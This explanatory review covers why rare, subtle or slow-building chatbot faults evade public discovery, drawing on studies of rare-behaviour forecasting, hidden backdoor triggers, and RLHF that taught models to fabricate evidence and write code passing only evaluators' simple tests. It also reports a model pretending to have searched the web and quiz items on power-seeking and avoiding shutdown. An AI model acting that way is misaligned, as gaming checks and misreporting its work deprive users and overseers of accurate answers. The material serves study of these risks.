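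The forecasts were useful but rough. They were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. A simpler statistical method had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250, and underestimated the danger in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the new method. A developer who receives an underestimate may release a model that should have stayed in testing.

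The researchers also tried a more ordinary use, in which businesses give a model different system prompts. They generated 100,000 of these prompts and asked the model multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding being switched off. Where no system prompt in the test had made the bad choice more likely than not, the forecast of the highest probability was off by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the simpler method. The questions were artificial, and a model that picks a bad option in a quiz may not take that action when it has the chance.

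Every forecast assumes that future prompts will come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users change their habits or attackers adapt to the model. Their forecasts also depend on ten extreme values, which vary by chance, and their experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. A chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day has 36.5 billion in a year, more than 700,000 times the number of prompts in a 50,000-prompt test. A developer also has to choose a behaviour to measure, so the method cannot forecast a kind of fault that nobody has thought of.

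Using real conversations brings the test prompts closer to what users type. Williams and colleagues predicted the right direction 84% of the time when the rate of a misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after release. But they greatly underestimated one misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, which sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and later measured 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real product, so unusual users were not the main problem in this case.

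Old conversations can still leave out the inputs that matter. The study excluded API use, business accounts and conversations with file attachments. It also could not include requests that people will make only after a new model or feature makes them possible. Outside researchers can try the method with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, but predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data.

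### Producing rare behaviour on purpose

Developers usually need examples of a fault to fix it, and a forecast gives them only a rate. Eshra and colleagues search for examples in stages. They run a batch of prompts, keep those that produce the most extreme answers, search for similar prompts, and repeat. If each round keeps the most extreme tenth, four rounds reach behaviour with a probability of about one in 10,000. The researchers can calculate that probability because they know what share of prompts they discarded in each round. They obtained estimates with as few as 200 evaluations.

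This works for long answers because a tester can see which of two answers is longer and follow the trend. Many faults give a tester no such trend to follow. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent either tries to break into a website or does not. The paper compares methods that receive only a yes or no for each answer and have to make a rare behaviour common without changing its character.

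To see what a behaviour looks like when it occurs naturally, the researchers had Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small language model, answer each of 20 short prompts from WildChat 50 million times. Software then searched the billion answers for seven simple behaviours, such as swearing, mentioning goblins or using a Chinese character. The researchers chose 21 combinations of prompt and behaviour, with natural rates from about one in 10 to one in 100,000. Each method had to produce the behaviour in at least 10% of its answers, and they measured how closely those answers matched the natural ones.

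No method was both efficient and accurate. When asked what an idiom meant, the original model would, on rare occasions, swear in the middle of an otherwise ordinary explanation. A version with a specially chosen system prompt swore at the user instead, and a method that alters the model's internal activity produced gibberish. A developer who studied those examples would learn little about the natural fault. Training a model on natural examples gave better results, but only after about a million runs of the model. Somebody also had to find those examples first by ordinary sampling, which these methods are supposed to avoid.

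The benchmark is also much easier than the problem developers face. Its prompts are fixed, while developers also have to search through possible prompts if nobody knows which one causes a fault. Its answers are at most 50 tokens (a few dozen words), and a simple text search can recognise each behaviour. In a small additional test, Xun and colleagues tried two more complicated behaviours, encouraging suicide and claiming to have a body, and every method did worse than on the main tasks.

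### Unusual circumstances

Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, has run that kind of search on a large scale. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to find more than 1,300 kinds of prompt that bring out odd or harmful behaviour in six openly available models. Many of the prompts look ordinary. One model made a sexual advance to someone who had spent hours scrubbing a kitchen floor and asked how to clean grout. Another answered an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat in Russian.

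Some of these behaviours appear in about 1% of answers to the prompt and others appear almost every time. Those rates are high compared with the previous examples, and anyone who typed the prompt a few hundred times would probably notice the fault, but few people have a reason to do so. Because the search looked for prompts that cause trouble, it cannot show how often real users write anything similar. It can also exploit a badly written test. For example, an early version of the automatic judge counted putting ice on the skin as self-harm, and the researchers had to refine its instructions using human reviewers' decisions.

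In the most serious example, a user described an illness that was using up his parents' savings and taking over his siblings' lives, and asked how to help them. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B encouraged him to end his life. No part of that situation is especially unusual, but the combination is. If three circumstances each applied to one conversation in 1,000 and were independent, all three would occur in one conversation in a billion, or once every ten days at 100 million conversations a day. Illness and money problems often come together, so the real rate would be higher. But the response may also depend on the exact wording or a fourth detail, which would make the triggering conversation rarer.

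Researchers can test such combinations by having one model play the user. *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* (Becker's Behavioral Health) describes SIM-VAIL, an automated audit that combined five psychological vulnerabilities with six reasons for talking to a chatbot. The resulting 30 simulated users held 810 conversations with nine chatbots. Concerning behaviour was most common with users who had psychosis or mania and least common with those who had obsessive-compulsive disorder, so a chatbot's average performance would not show how much its behaviour varies between users.

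If the researchers divided the conversations evenly, each simulated user spoke to each chatbot three times. Three conversations have only a 27% chance of revealing a fault that occurs in one in ten conversations. An audit of this size can show which groups face more risk, but it will miss most faults that are rare within a group.

A much larger audit by Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), leading models were far less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions. But most were still too willing to help with tasks such as writing a farewell note, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. A company that tests such requests and signs of distress separately may miss this fault, because it appears when the same user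 brings both.

### Long conversations and less-used languages

Long conversations are difficult to test because every reply becomes part of the input for the next one, so two people who start with the same question may end up having very different conversations. A user who posts the last reply from a conversation of 300 messages has shown that a fault exists, but other users would need the earlier messages, and perhaps the same account history, to reproduce it. The copying that helped to confirm GPT-4o's sycophancy is therefore much harder in long conversations.

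Tests of long conversations have also used fairly few turns. SIM-VAIL stopped after at most 10. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 20-turn conversations with ChatGPT to see whether it would reinforce a user's delusions. Conversations with nearly the same overall level of a behaviour differed greatly in how it developed from turn to turn, so an average could give the same score to one that began badly and improved and one that did the opposite. Some families have linked deaths to far longer conversations.

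There is some evidence that conversation length matters less for ordinary faults. Williams and colleagues regenerate only one reply in each conversation, and in early experiments they found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. This is encouraging for predicting common misbehaviour across all of ChatGPT, but it is weaker evidence about extremely long conversations, which may be too rare to affect the overall rates even if a model behaves very badly in them.

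The results can also go out of date quickly. Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API endpoint (the address through which software reaches a model) two months apart and found that its behaviour had completely reversed. This matters little for common inputs, because the public will test the changed model within hours. But a rare input may not be tried again before the next change, so the public may never collect enough examples from any one version to recognise a pattern.

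Faults in less-used languages are hard to find mainly because few conversations take place in those languages. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, one in 100,000 of them is in a particular language, and a fault affects one in 10,000 conversations in that language. There would be 1,000 conversations a day in the language, and the fault would appear about once every ten days. If half of all conversations were in English, a fault with the same rate in English would appear 5,000 times a day. Speakers of the less-used language would face the same risk in each conversation, but together they would have far fewer chances to discover the fault.

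The failure rate may also differ between languages, since models generally learn from much less text in some of them. Finding no failures in English therefore does not rule them out in another language. Many research tools would not reveal the difference. PosteriorBench, for instance, uses only English prompts, so its billion answers do not show how the same model responds in Yoruba or Quechua.

### Deliberately hidden triggers

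In the extreme case, somebody has hidden the trigger on purpose. A person who can influence a model's training may be able to install a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally unless the input contains a secret signal. If the signal were 12 random lower-case letters, there would be about 95 quadrillion possibilities, and trying them all at 100 million a day would take more than two million years. Ordinary users do not type random strings, so applying the rule of three to billions of their conversations would limit the failure rate only for normal conversations. The person who knows the signal could still cause the failure at any time. A trigger made from an ordinary phrase would be easier to hit by accident, but whoever hit it might see one strange answer without knowing which words had caused it. Investigators would need to examine the model itself or the way it was trained to find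 a well-hidden trigger.

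## Plausible errors that users cannot recognise

The public learns nothing from a chatbot's wrong answer unless somebody recognises that it is wrong. This third step of the discovery chain was easy with GPT-4o's flattery, which was often absurd. It is much harder with an ordinary factual mistake in clear, confident prose, because people mostly ask about things they do not know.

Suppose a tenant asks how long her landlord has to return a deposit. The chatbot tells her 60 days, but the law where she lives allows only 30. She asked because she didn't know the rule, so she can't tell that the answer is wrong. When the landlord pays on day 55, she has no reason to question it. To her, the conversation looks just like one in which the chatbot was right, so she doesn't post it publicly as an error.

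People who know the rule are also less likely to receive the wrong answer, because they probably ask about it less often. Suppose one adult in 50 knows the rule. If these people asked as often as everyone else, they would receive 2% of the wrong answers, but if they asked a tenth as often, they would receive about 0.2%.

### Services that buyers cannot judge

Economists have long studied a similar problem in other markets. A buyer can see the colour of a shirt before paying for it, and can judge a restaurant meal after eating it. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni described another kind of good, the credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after use. After an appendix is removed, for example, the patient feels the same whether or not it was diseased.

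Users can easily judge some chatbot answers after using them. A bad recipe produces a bad dinner, and a program that crashes has obviously failed. But someone who asks for a summary of a 60-page contract usually wants to avoid reading the contract, so they may never find out that the summary left out a penalty clause.

Markets for credence goods, whose quality buyers can't judge even after the purchase, rely on other people to check it. Licensing boards examine surgeons before they can practise, and a pathologist can look at a removed appendix. Customer reviews are a poor substitute for these checks, because patients can rate a surgeon's manner but not whether the operation was necessary. Often only the user reads a chatbot's answer, so nobody else can check it.

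### Medical decisions

A randomised study of health advice shows how much can go wrong in conversations that look normal. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of a patient, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. Participants chose what the patient should do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

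The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a web search or their own knowledge. Each group provided 600 responses.

When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times theirs. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

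Some of the loss happened because people left out important details. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with only part of the necessary information. The models therefore mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. Participants then had trouble choosing among the suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

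Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Each saw only their own answer, and the second sounds like reasonable advice for a headache. Some users did steer the conversation away from a mistake, and one seems to have withheld information on purpose to test the model's suggestions.

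The study's main result was that people with a chatbot did no better than people without one. No participant could have reported this, because seeing it required a control group. Simulated users would not have revealed it either. When Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and its scores across scenarios were unrelated to those of real people.

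The participants were not ill, and the researchers collected the data in 2024, so the results may not hold for frightened patients or for current models. A real patient whose symptoms got worse might also discover the mistake, but could easily blame the illness instead.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Bean's participants had to describe a case as well as judge the advice. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied only the judging. In their first experiment, 122 people in the United States read a model's answers and explanations for 40 questions and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. The questions were either exam questions, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, or trivia questions, answered by a version of GPT-4o.

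The researchers used a statistic called the AUC to measure how well people separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUC is the chance that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Participants scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' own confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to their answers, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. Chatbot users do not normally see these probabilities.

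At an AUC of 0.59, users' confidence is of little use for finding errors through public probing. Suppose a person reads 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and their confidence in right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width. If they doubt 10% of the right answers, they will doubt 90 right answers and only about 17 wrong ones, so about five out of six of their suspicions will be mistaken. A company that receives such complaints has some reason to discount them. With an AUC of 0.75, a person who doubted the same share of right answers would catch about 37 of the 100 errors.

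In a second experiment, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied how long the explanations were and how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were right. When the exam-question groups had to answer the questions themselves, 82% of their responses agreed with the model. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

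Both experiments used models that are now old, and the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. Answers to everyday questions may be easier to judge. But the participants knew their job was to look for mistakes, and few people are looking for mistakes when they ask a chatbot for help.

### News answers checked by journalists

Trained checkers can find errors that ordinary readers would accept. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the study *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) with the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated 2,709 answers to questions about the news. The answers came from the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity in May and June 2025.

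The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sources were a significant problem in 31%, for example because a cited article did not support the claim. Accuracy was a significant problem in 20% and missing context in 14%.

Readers need to know much more to spot some of these errors than others. Weeks after Pope Francis died, three of the chatbots told at least one broadcaster that he was still pope, an error many readers would have noticed. Perplexity wrote that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, when the law does not regulate it. A reader would need some knowledge of Czech law to notice the mistake. Copilot reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and linked to a BBC article from 2006, so the reader would have to open the link and check the date. Perplexity's answer about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham included three quotations,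 two of which were apparently invented and one altered.

Few people seem to open such links. According to *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, The Decoder's summary of a 2026 Reuters Institute survey, only 4% of respondents in 27 markets often or always click through from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines. The share among people who use chatbots for news is probably higher, because many respondents do not use them for news at all. Among those who do, 44% trust what they read there, compared with 17% of other people.

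The 45% figure needs some caution because the questions included a request to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible. Ordinary users rarely ask for this, and it may have caused some of the sourcing problems. The broadcasters also have an interest in how chatbots treat their work. The first objection applies less to the figure for accuracy problems, which is still high at one answer in five. No newer round seems to have replaced the 2025 figures, as Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows them still in use in July 2026.

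A smaller British project, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, tested newer models. Its fact checkers put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026. The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the central false claims about the more sensitive topics. But they sometimes presented old information as current, or described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

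One mistake was particularly hard to spot. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the project, says that Full Fact asked chatbots how many migrants had arrived in the UK by small boat in the first half of 2026. On 4 August, Gemini answered 12,210. It had apparently subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July from the total up to 1 August, 14,526. The result wrongly includes people who arrived on 1 August, but the subtraction is correct, so a reader who repeated it would have confirmed the wrong number.

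Asking the same questions every day also exposed errors that someone who asked only once would miss. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several models correctly answered 2025 on some days, counting the women's team, and 2022 on others. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, said that the chatbots used the same confident tone whether an answer was right, out of date or about something that had not yet happened.

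### Why user ratings do not help

A company could try to find these errors by asking users to rate each answer, but users can judge only what they can see, so a wrong answer that looks good gets a good rating. If the company then trains its model on these ratings, the model may become better at looking right without being right more often.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two small models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's judgments of a model's answers, train a separate model to predict those judgments, and then adjust the original model so that its answers score well with the separate one.

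In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, who had three minutes to decide which answer was right. These evaluators could consult the passage and earned a bonus for correct decisions, advantages that chatbot users seldom have.

Evaluators accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before the training and 65.1% after it. In a second version, whose training used general preferences from a public website where people compare chatbots, the figure rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The model's accuracy barely changed in either version. The evaluators reported that the trained models invented or selectively quoted evidence and built consistent arguments for false conclusions.

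The other task was programming. Evaluators usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. It learned to write programs that passed the evaluators' tests but failed on harder inputs. The programs also became less readable, and the share of wrong programs that evaluators accepted rose by about 18 percentage points.

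We cannot infer from the experiment how often current chatbots mislead people in this way, because companies have since trained far larger models with more elaborate methods, and the programming reward was deliberately crude. The experiment does show that ordinary training on hurried human judgments can produce the effect without anyone intending it. The EBU report cites a related explanation that OpenAI researchers gave in 2025. Training favours guessing because common tests give a model credit for a lucky guess and none for answering "I don't know".

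Ratings are even less useful when the user likes the error. In one of the experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants considered hypothetical personal conflicts and an AI's response to them. The researchers compared sycophantic responses with others:

| What participants rated | Effect of a sycophantic response, in rating points |
|---|---|
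| Belief that they were in the right | +2.1 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.3 |
| Quality of the response | +0.6 |
| Likelihood of returning to the AI | +0.8 |
| Trust in the AI's performance | +0.5 |
| Moral trust in the AI | +0.6 |

The first two effects are the largest, and they are the ones that could harm the user or other people. A company that measures satisfaction would see the other four as signs of success. If it used satisfaction ratings to choose between two versions of a chatbot, it would tend to pick the more sycophantic one, as OpenAI found with the GPT-4o update that it withdrew. Because the conflicts were hypothetical, people might react differently when a real friendship is at stake, though they would also have more reason to want to hear that they were right.

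### When somebody else checks the answer

Plausible errors do become public when the answer reaches a person who can check it. Invented court decisions are the best-known example. In March 2023, lawyers for Roberto Mata, who was suing the airline Avianca over an injury on a flight, filed a brief in a New York federal court. The brief cited several cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and ChatGPT had answered yes. Two weeks after the filing, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find the cases. In June the judge fined Mata's lawyers and their firm $5,000.

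Mata's lawyer did not recognise the error, even though he was a professional. The opposing side discovered it because they had a strong motive to look for mistakes and access to databases of real decisions. Court filings are also largely public, so reporters could read the full account. Courts in several countries have since found invented citations in other lawyers' filings.

Even this kind of check works best on the crudest mistakes. A search quickly shows whether a case exists, but somebody has to read the judgment to find out whether the chatbot has misdescribed what the judge decided. In *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, which the High Court in London considered in 2025, 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. Others existed but did not contain the quoted words or did not support the argument.

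Most legal questions never reach a court. If a chatbot wrongly tells an employee that the deadline for a claim has passed, she will probably not file it, so no opposing lawyer will check the advice. The many known cases of invented citations are therefore good evidence about court filings, but they reveal little about legal advice in general.

Experts can also test a chatbot on purpose. A tax adviser may ask it about tax out of curiosity and post the mistakes. Thousands of other specialists can do the same in their own fields, which probably exposes many errors in answers to standard questions. Such testing is less likely to expose an error that depends on one person's circumstances, since the expert is unlikely to think of the same combination of circumstances. In some fields, such as dangerous biology, even specialists can misjudge whether an answer would work.

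### Whether better models solve the problem

Chatbots have become more accurate, which leaves fewer mistakes for users to miss, but the first mistakes to disappear may be those that users could see. The EBU report offers some evidence of this by comparing the BBC's answers from 2025 with an earlier round from December 2024. Answers with no link to a source, a fault any reader can see, fell from 25 of 362 in the first round to one of 237 in the second. Significant problems with accuracy fell only from 31% to 25%, and two of the four chatbots did not improve on accuracy. The comparison is rough because the BBC used different versions of some products in the two rounds.

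This matters for public probing. Suppose, for example, that users recognise half of all obvious errors and one in 1,000 subtle ones, and that a new model makes 90% fewer obvious errors but only 30% fewer subtle ones.

| Per day | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Subtle errors | 900,000 | 630,000 |
| All errors | 1,000,000 | 640,000 |
| Errors that users recognise | 50,900 | 5,630 |

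Errors fall by 36%, but the number that users recognise falls by 89%. Anyone who judged the new model by complaints on social media would greatly overestimate its improvement. People may also check less often as a chatbot becomes more reliable, which would reduce complaints further.

The newer models in Full Fact's project do not fit this pattern perfectly. Gemini's boat figure was a subtle error, but TRT Haber also reports that on 15 September DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Most British readers would have noticed that error at once. Chatbots that get more facts right may still show poor judgment. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that got facts right but failed on context, and so subtly made conspiracy theories seem more legitimate.

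Developers could make errors easier to recognise by having chatbots say when they are unsure. When Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording of explanations to the model's confidence, people became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Their own answers did not become more accurate, because they knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. But users who see a warning can at least ask someone else.

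The usefulness of a model's warnings depends on how well it can distinguish its wrong answers from its correct ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published measurements and finds that models usually score between 0.70 and 0.85 on this, on the same scale where people scored about 0.6. To cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, a model would have to withhold more than half of its correct ones, and would answer fewer than 40 of every 100 questions.

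Few users would want a chatbot that refused so often, and companies have moved towards fewer refusals. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, found that chatbots declined to answer 31% of its news questions in August 2024 and none a year later, according to the EBU report. NewsGuard linked this change to a rise in false answers, which, unlike refusals, don't show users that there is something to check.

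## Slow effects that no single conversation shows

People may recognise that something is wrong in their lives without connecting it to a chatbot. Making that connection is the fourth step of the discovery chain. Suppose a man has used a chatbot every day for a year. He sees his friends less and finds it harder to write a letter on his own, but he has also changed jobs and moved to another city. He may well notice that he is lonely, but he can't tell whether he would be less lonely without the chatbot, and nothing in his chat history would settle it.

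Dependence, loss of skill, narrower opinions and social withdrawal can build up over weeks or years of chatbot use. Every reply may be accurate and polite, so a user may have no transcript to post that shows the problem. Because these problems also have many other causes, finding out whether the chatbot contributed requires comparing its users with similar people who used it less or not at all.

### Rare birth defects and common heart attacks

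Drug regulators have faced the same problem for decades. Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children, many of whom had hands or feet growing almost directly from the trunk. In 1961 two doctors, William McBride in Australia and Widukind Lenz in West Germany, separately linked these defects to the drug, and its maker withdrew it from the German market that November.

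Suppose a defect normally affects one baby in 100,000, and a doctor delivers 200 babies a year. The chance that she sees three cases in one year is about one in 750 million. If she does see three, she has good reason to look for a cause, and she needs no comparison group because she knows the normal number is close to zero. Doctors' reports can expose a drug like this even though doctors report only a small share of the reactions they see, but in this case it still took four years.

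Merck's painkiller Vioxx, sold from 1999, raised the risk of heart attacks, which are already common among older people. Suppose a doctor has 1,000 patients with a 1% risk of a heart attack each year, and 100 of them take a drug that doubles the risk. She should expect 11 heart attacks a year instead of 10. Chance alone would often change the number by three or more, so she would have no reason to suspect the drug.

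Researchers needed trials to find that the painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks. In a trial published in 2000, people taking Vioxx had more heart attacks than people taking naproxen, another painkiller, but Vioxx's maker, Merck, argued that naproxen might have protected the people who took it. A later trial compared Vioxx with a placebo in about 2,600 people. Forty-six people on Vioxx had a heart attack, a stroke or a similar event, compared with 26 on the placebo, and Merck withdrew the drug in 2004. Researchers also found a raised risk in the medical records of about 1.4 million Californian members of the health insurer Kaiser Permanente.

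Absurd praise for stopping medication is easier to trace to a chatbot because hardly anything else produces it, as was the case with thalidomide and the birth defect it caused. Loneliness is harder to trace to a chatbot, just as a heart attack is hard to trace to a drug, because plenty of people who have never used a chatbot are lonely.

### How many people a comparison needs

Suppose 10% of people would become seriously lonely in a given year without a chatbot, and 11% would with one. A trial that compares the two groups needs approximately this many people in each:

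**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²**

p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 0.10 and 0.11. The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, so a trial of a harmless chatbot would raise a false alarm 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%, the chance that the trial detects a real difference of this size. The result is 7.84 × 0.1879 ÷ 0.0001, or about 14,700 people per group.

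| Rise in the rate | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| From 10% to 20% | About 200 |
| From 10% to 12% | About 3,800 |
| From 10% to 11% | About 14,700 |
| From 10% to 10.5% | About 58,000 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the required sample size, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Among 100 million users, a rise of one percentage point would mean a million more seriously lonely people. That would bring the total to 11 million, and the chatbot would not be to blame for ten million of them. A lonely user who publicly blamed the chatbot would therefore probably be wrong, and readers would be right to doubt the post.

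### Trials of chatbots and loneliness

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest early trials, which the MIT Media Lab ran with OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more expressive one, and to discuss personal subjects, impersonal subjects or anything they liked.

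On average, participants finished the month slightly less lonely, but they also socialised slightly less. We can't infer much about chatbots from either change, because every group used one. The researchers note that holidays or the change of season could have caused both.

The trial could compare one kind of chatbot use with another. In the March 2025 version of the paper, people who used either voice were a little less lonely than those who typed, once the analysis adjusted for how long they talked. But people talked longer with the voices, and adjusting for something the treatment itself changes can produce misleading differences. The abstract of a revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects from any of the assigned conditions.

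Both versions report that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on it. The researchers accounted for each person's loneliness at the start. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the five minutes, so something else in their lives during the month could have affected both their use and their loneliness.

Self-selection can produce a large gap in loneliness between heavy users and other people even when a chatbot has no effect on loneliness. Suppose 20% of people are lonely, and that 20% of lonely people become heavy users compared with 5% of everyone else. Half of heavy users would then be lonely, compared with about 17% of people who aren't heavy users. Anyone who compared only these two groups might conclude that heavy use nearly triples the risk of loneliness.

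The UK government's AI Security Institute avoided this problem by randomly assigning the chatbot's personality. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the internal activity of the open model Llama-3.1-70B to make five versions. The warmest acted like a friend, made jokes and claimed to have feelings, and the coldest was formal and distant. For four weeks, 2,028 adults, chosen to match the UK population, talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers also randomly assigned them to talk about either emotional subjects or British politics.

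The warmer, "relationship-seeking" versions were at first 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session their lead had shrunk to four. People's sadness at the end of conversations, a sign of attachment, rose during the month, and rose faster with the warmer versions. By the end, those who had used a warmer version were also nearly six points more interested in seeking AI companionship. A company that asked users to rate only their first conversation would have learned that they liked the warmer version, but not how their engagement and attachment changed afterwards.

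The month had no discernible effect on health. Compared with the colder versions, the warmer ones changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores vary), with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. For social health, which covers loneliness and contact with others, the change was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out a large average effect over a month, but not the kind of effect in the sample-size example. If scores follow a bell curve and 10% of people fall below some level of good health, a drop of 0.05 standard deviations would raise that share to about 10.9%.

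Averages can also hide differences between people. Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants wanted the AI more as the weeks passed while liking it less, a pattern they regard as a possible sign of dependency. They estimate that one more person will develop this pattern for every 23 who use a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if they also discuss emotional subjects. The pattern is based on ratings and is not a diagnosis. Most people who showed it would have done so with a cold version too, so none of them could know whether the warmth was responsible.

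### Comparisons with something other than a chatbot

Kirk and colleagues mainly compared warm chatbots with cold ones, which cannot show whether either is better than nothing. The early comparison between Vioxx and naproxen had the same weakness. Some smaller trials compared chatbots with other activities. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to talk to a companion chatbot or play word games every day for three weeks. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot when the researchers checked four weeks later.

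The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes another such trial. For two weeks, 296 new students each either exchanged messages with a randomly chosen fellow student, talked to a supportive chatbot or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who wrote to another student became less lonely. The chatbot did no harm compared with the journal, but a student who used it in place of human contact would have missed a benefit, and people rarely complain about that kind of loss.

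People who have never used a chatbot are becoming hard to find, so Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, took AI away from existing users. They randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses and checked for ChatGPT use on other devices.

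Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group, and the 14-day group also met more people in person. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Emotional state and general well-being did not change significantly.

Few of these people used ChatGPT as a companion. Most (84%) used it mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that without AI they had asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues. If this explains the result, the harm came from talking to other people less, and someone who read every ChatGPT transcript would have found only ordinary requests for help. Even the people who gave up AI often saw no change. In their written comments, 42% described better social interactions,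 but another 42% described little or no difference.

There are reasons to be cautious about the estimate. Zhao and colleagues designed the trial to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, three times the one they found. Participants knew which group they were in. They had also said in advance that they would give up AI for $40 a week, so people who depend on it heavily may not have taken part. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the 14-day group. The researchers got similar results when they adjusted for the dropouts, but no adjustment can fully replace the missing answers.

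### Beliefs and opinions

Beliefs can also change gradually. In the UK trial, using a warm version for a month made people about five points out of 100 more inclined to believe that AI is really conscious. In a separate study, Kirk and colleagues gave about 1,500 people just one conversation and found no significant effect on this belief a month later, so a one-session test would have missed the change.

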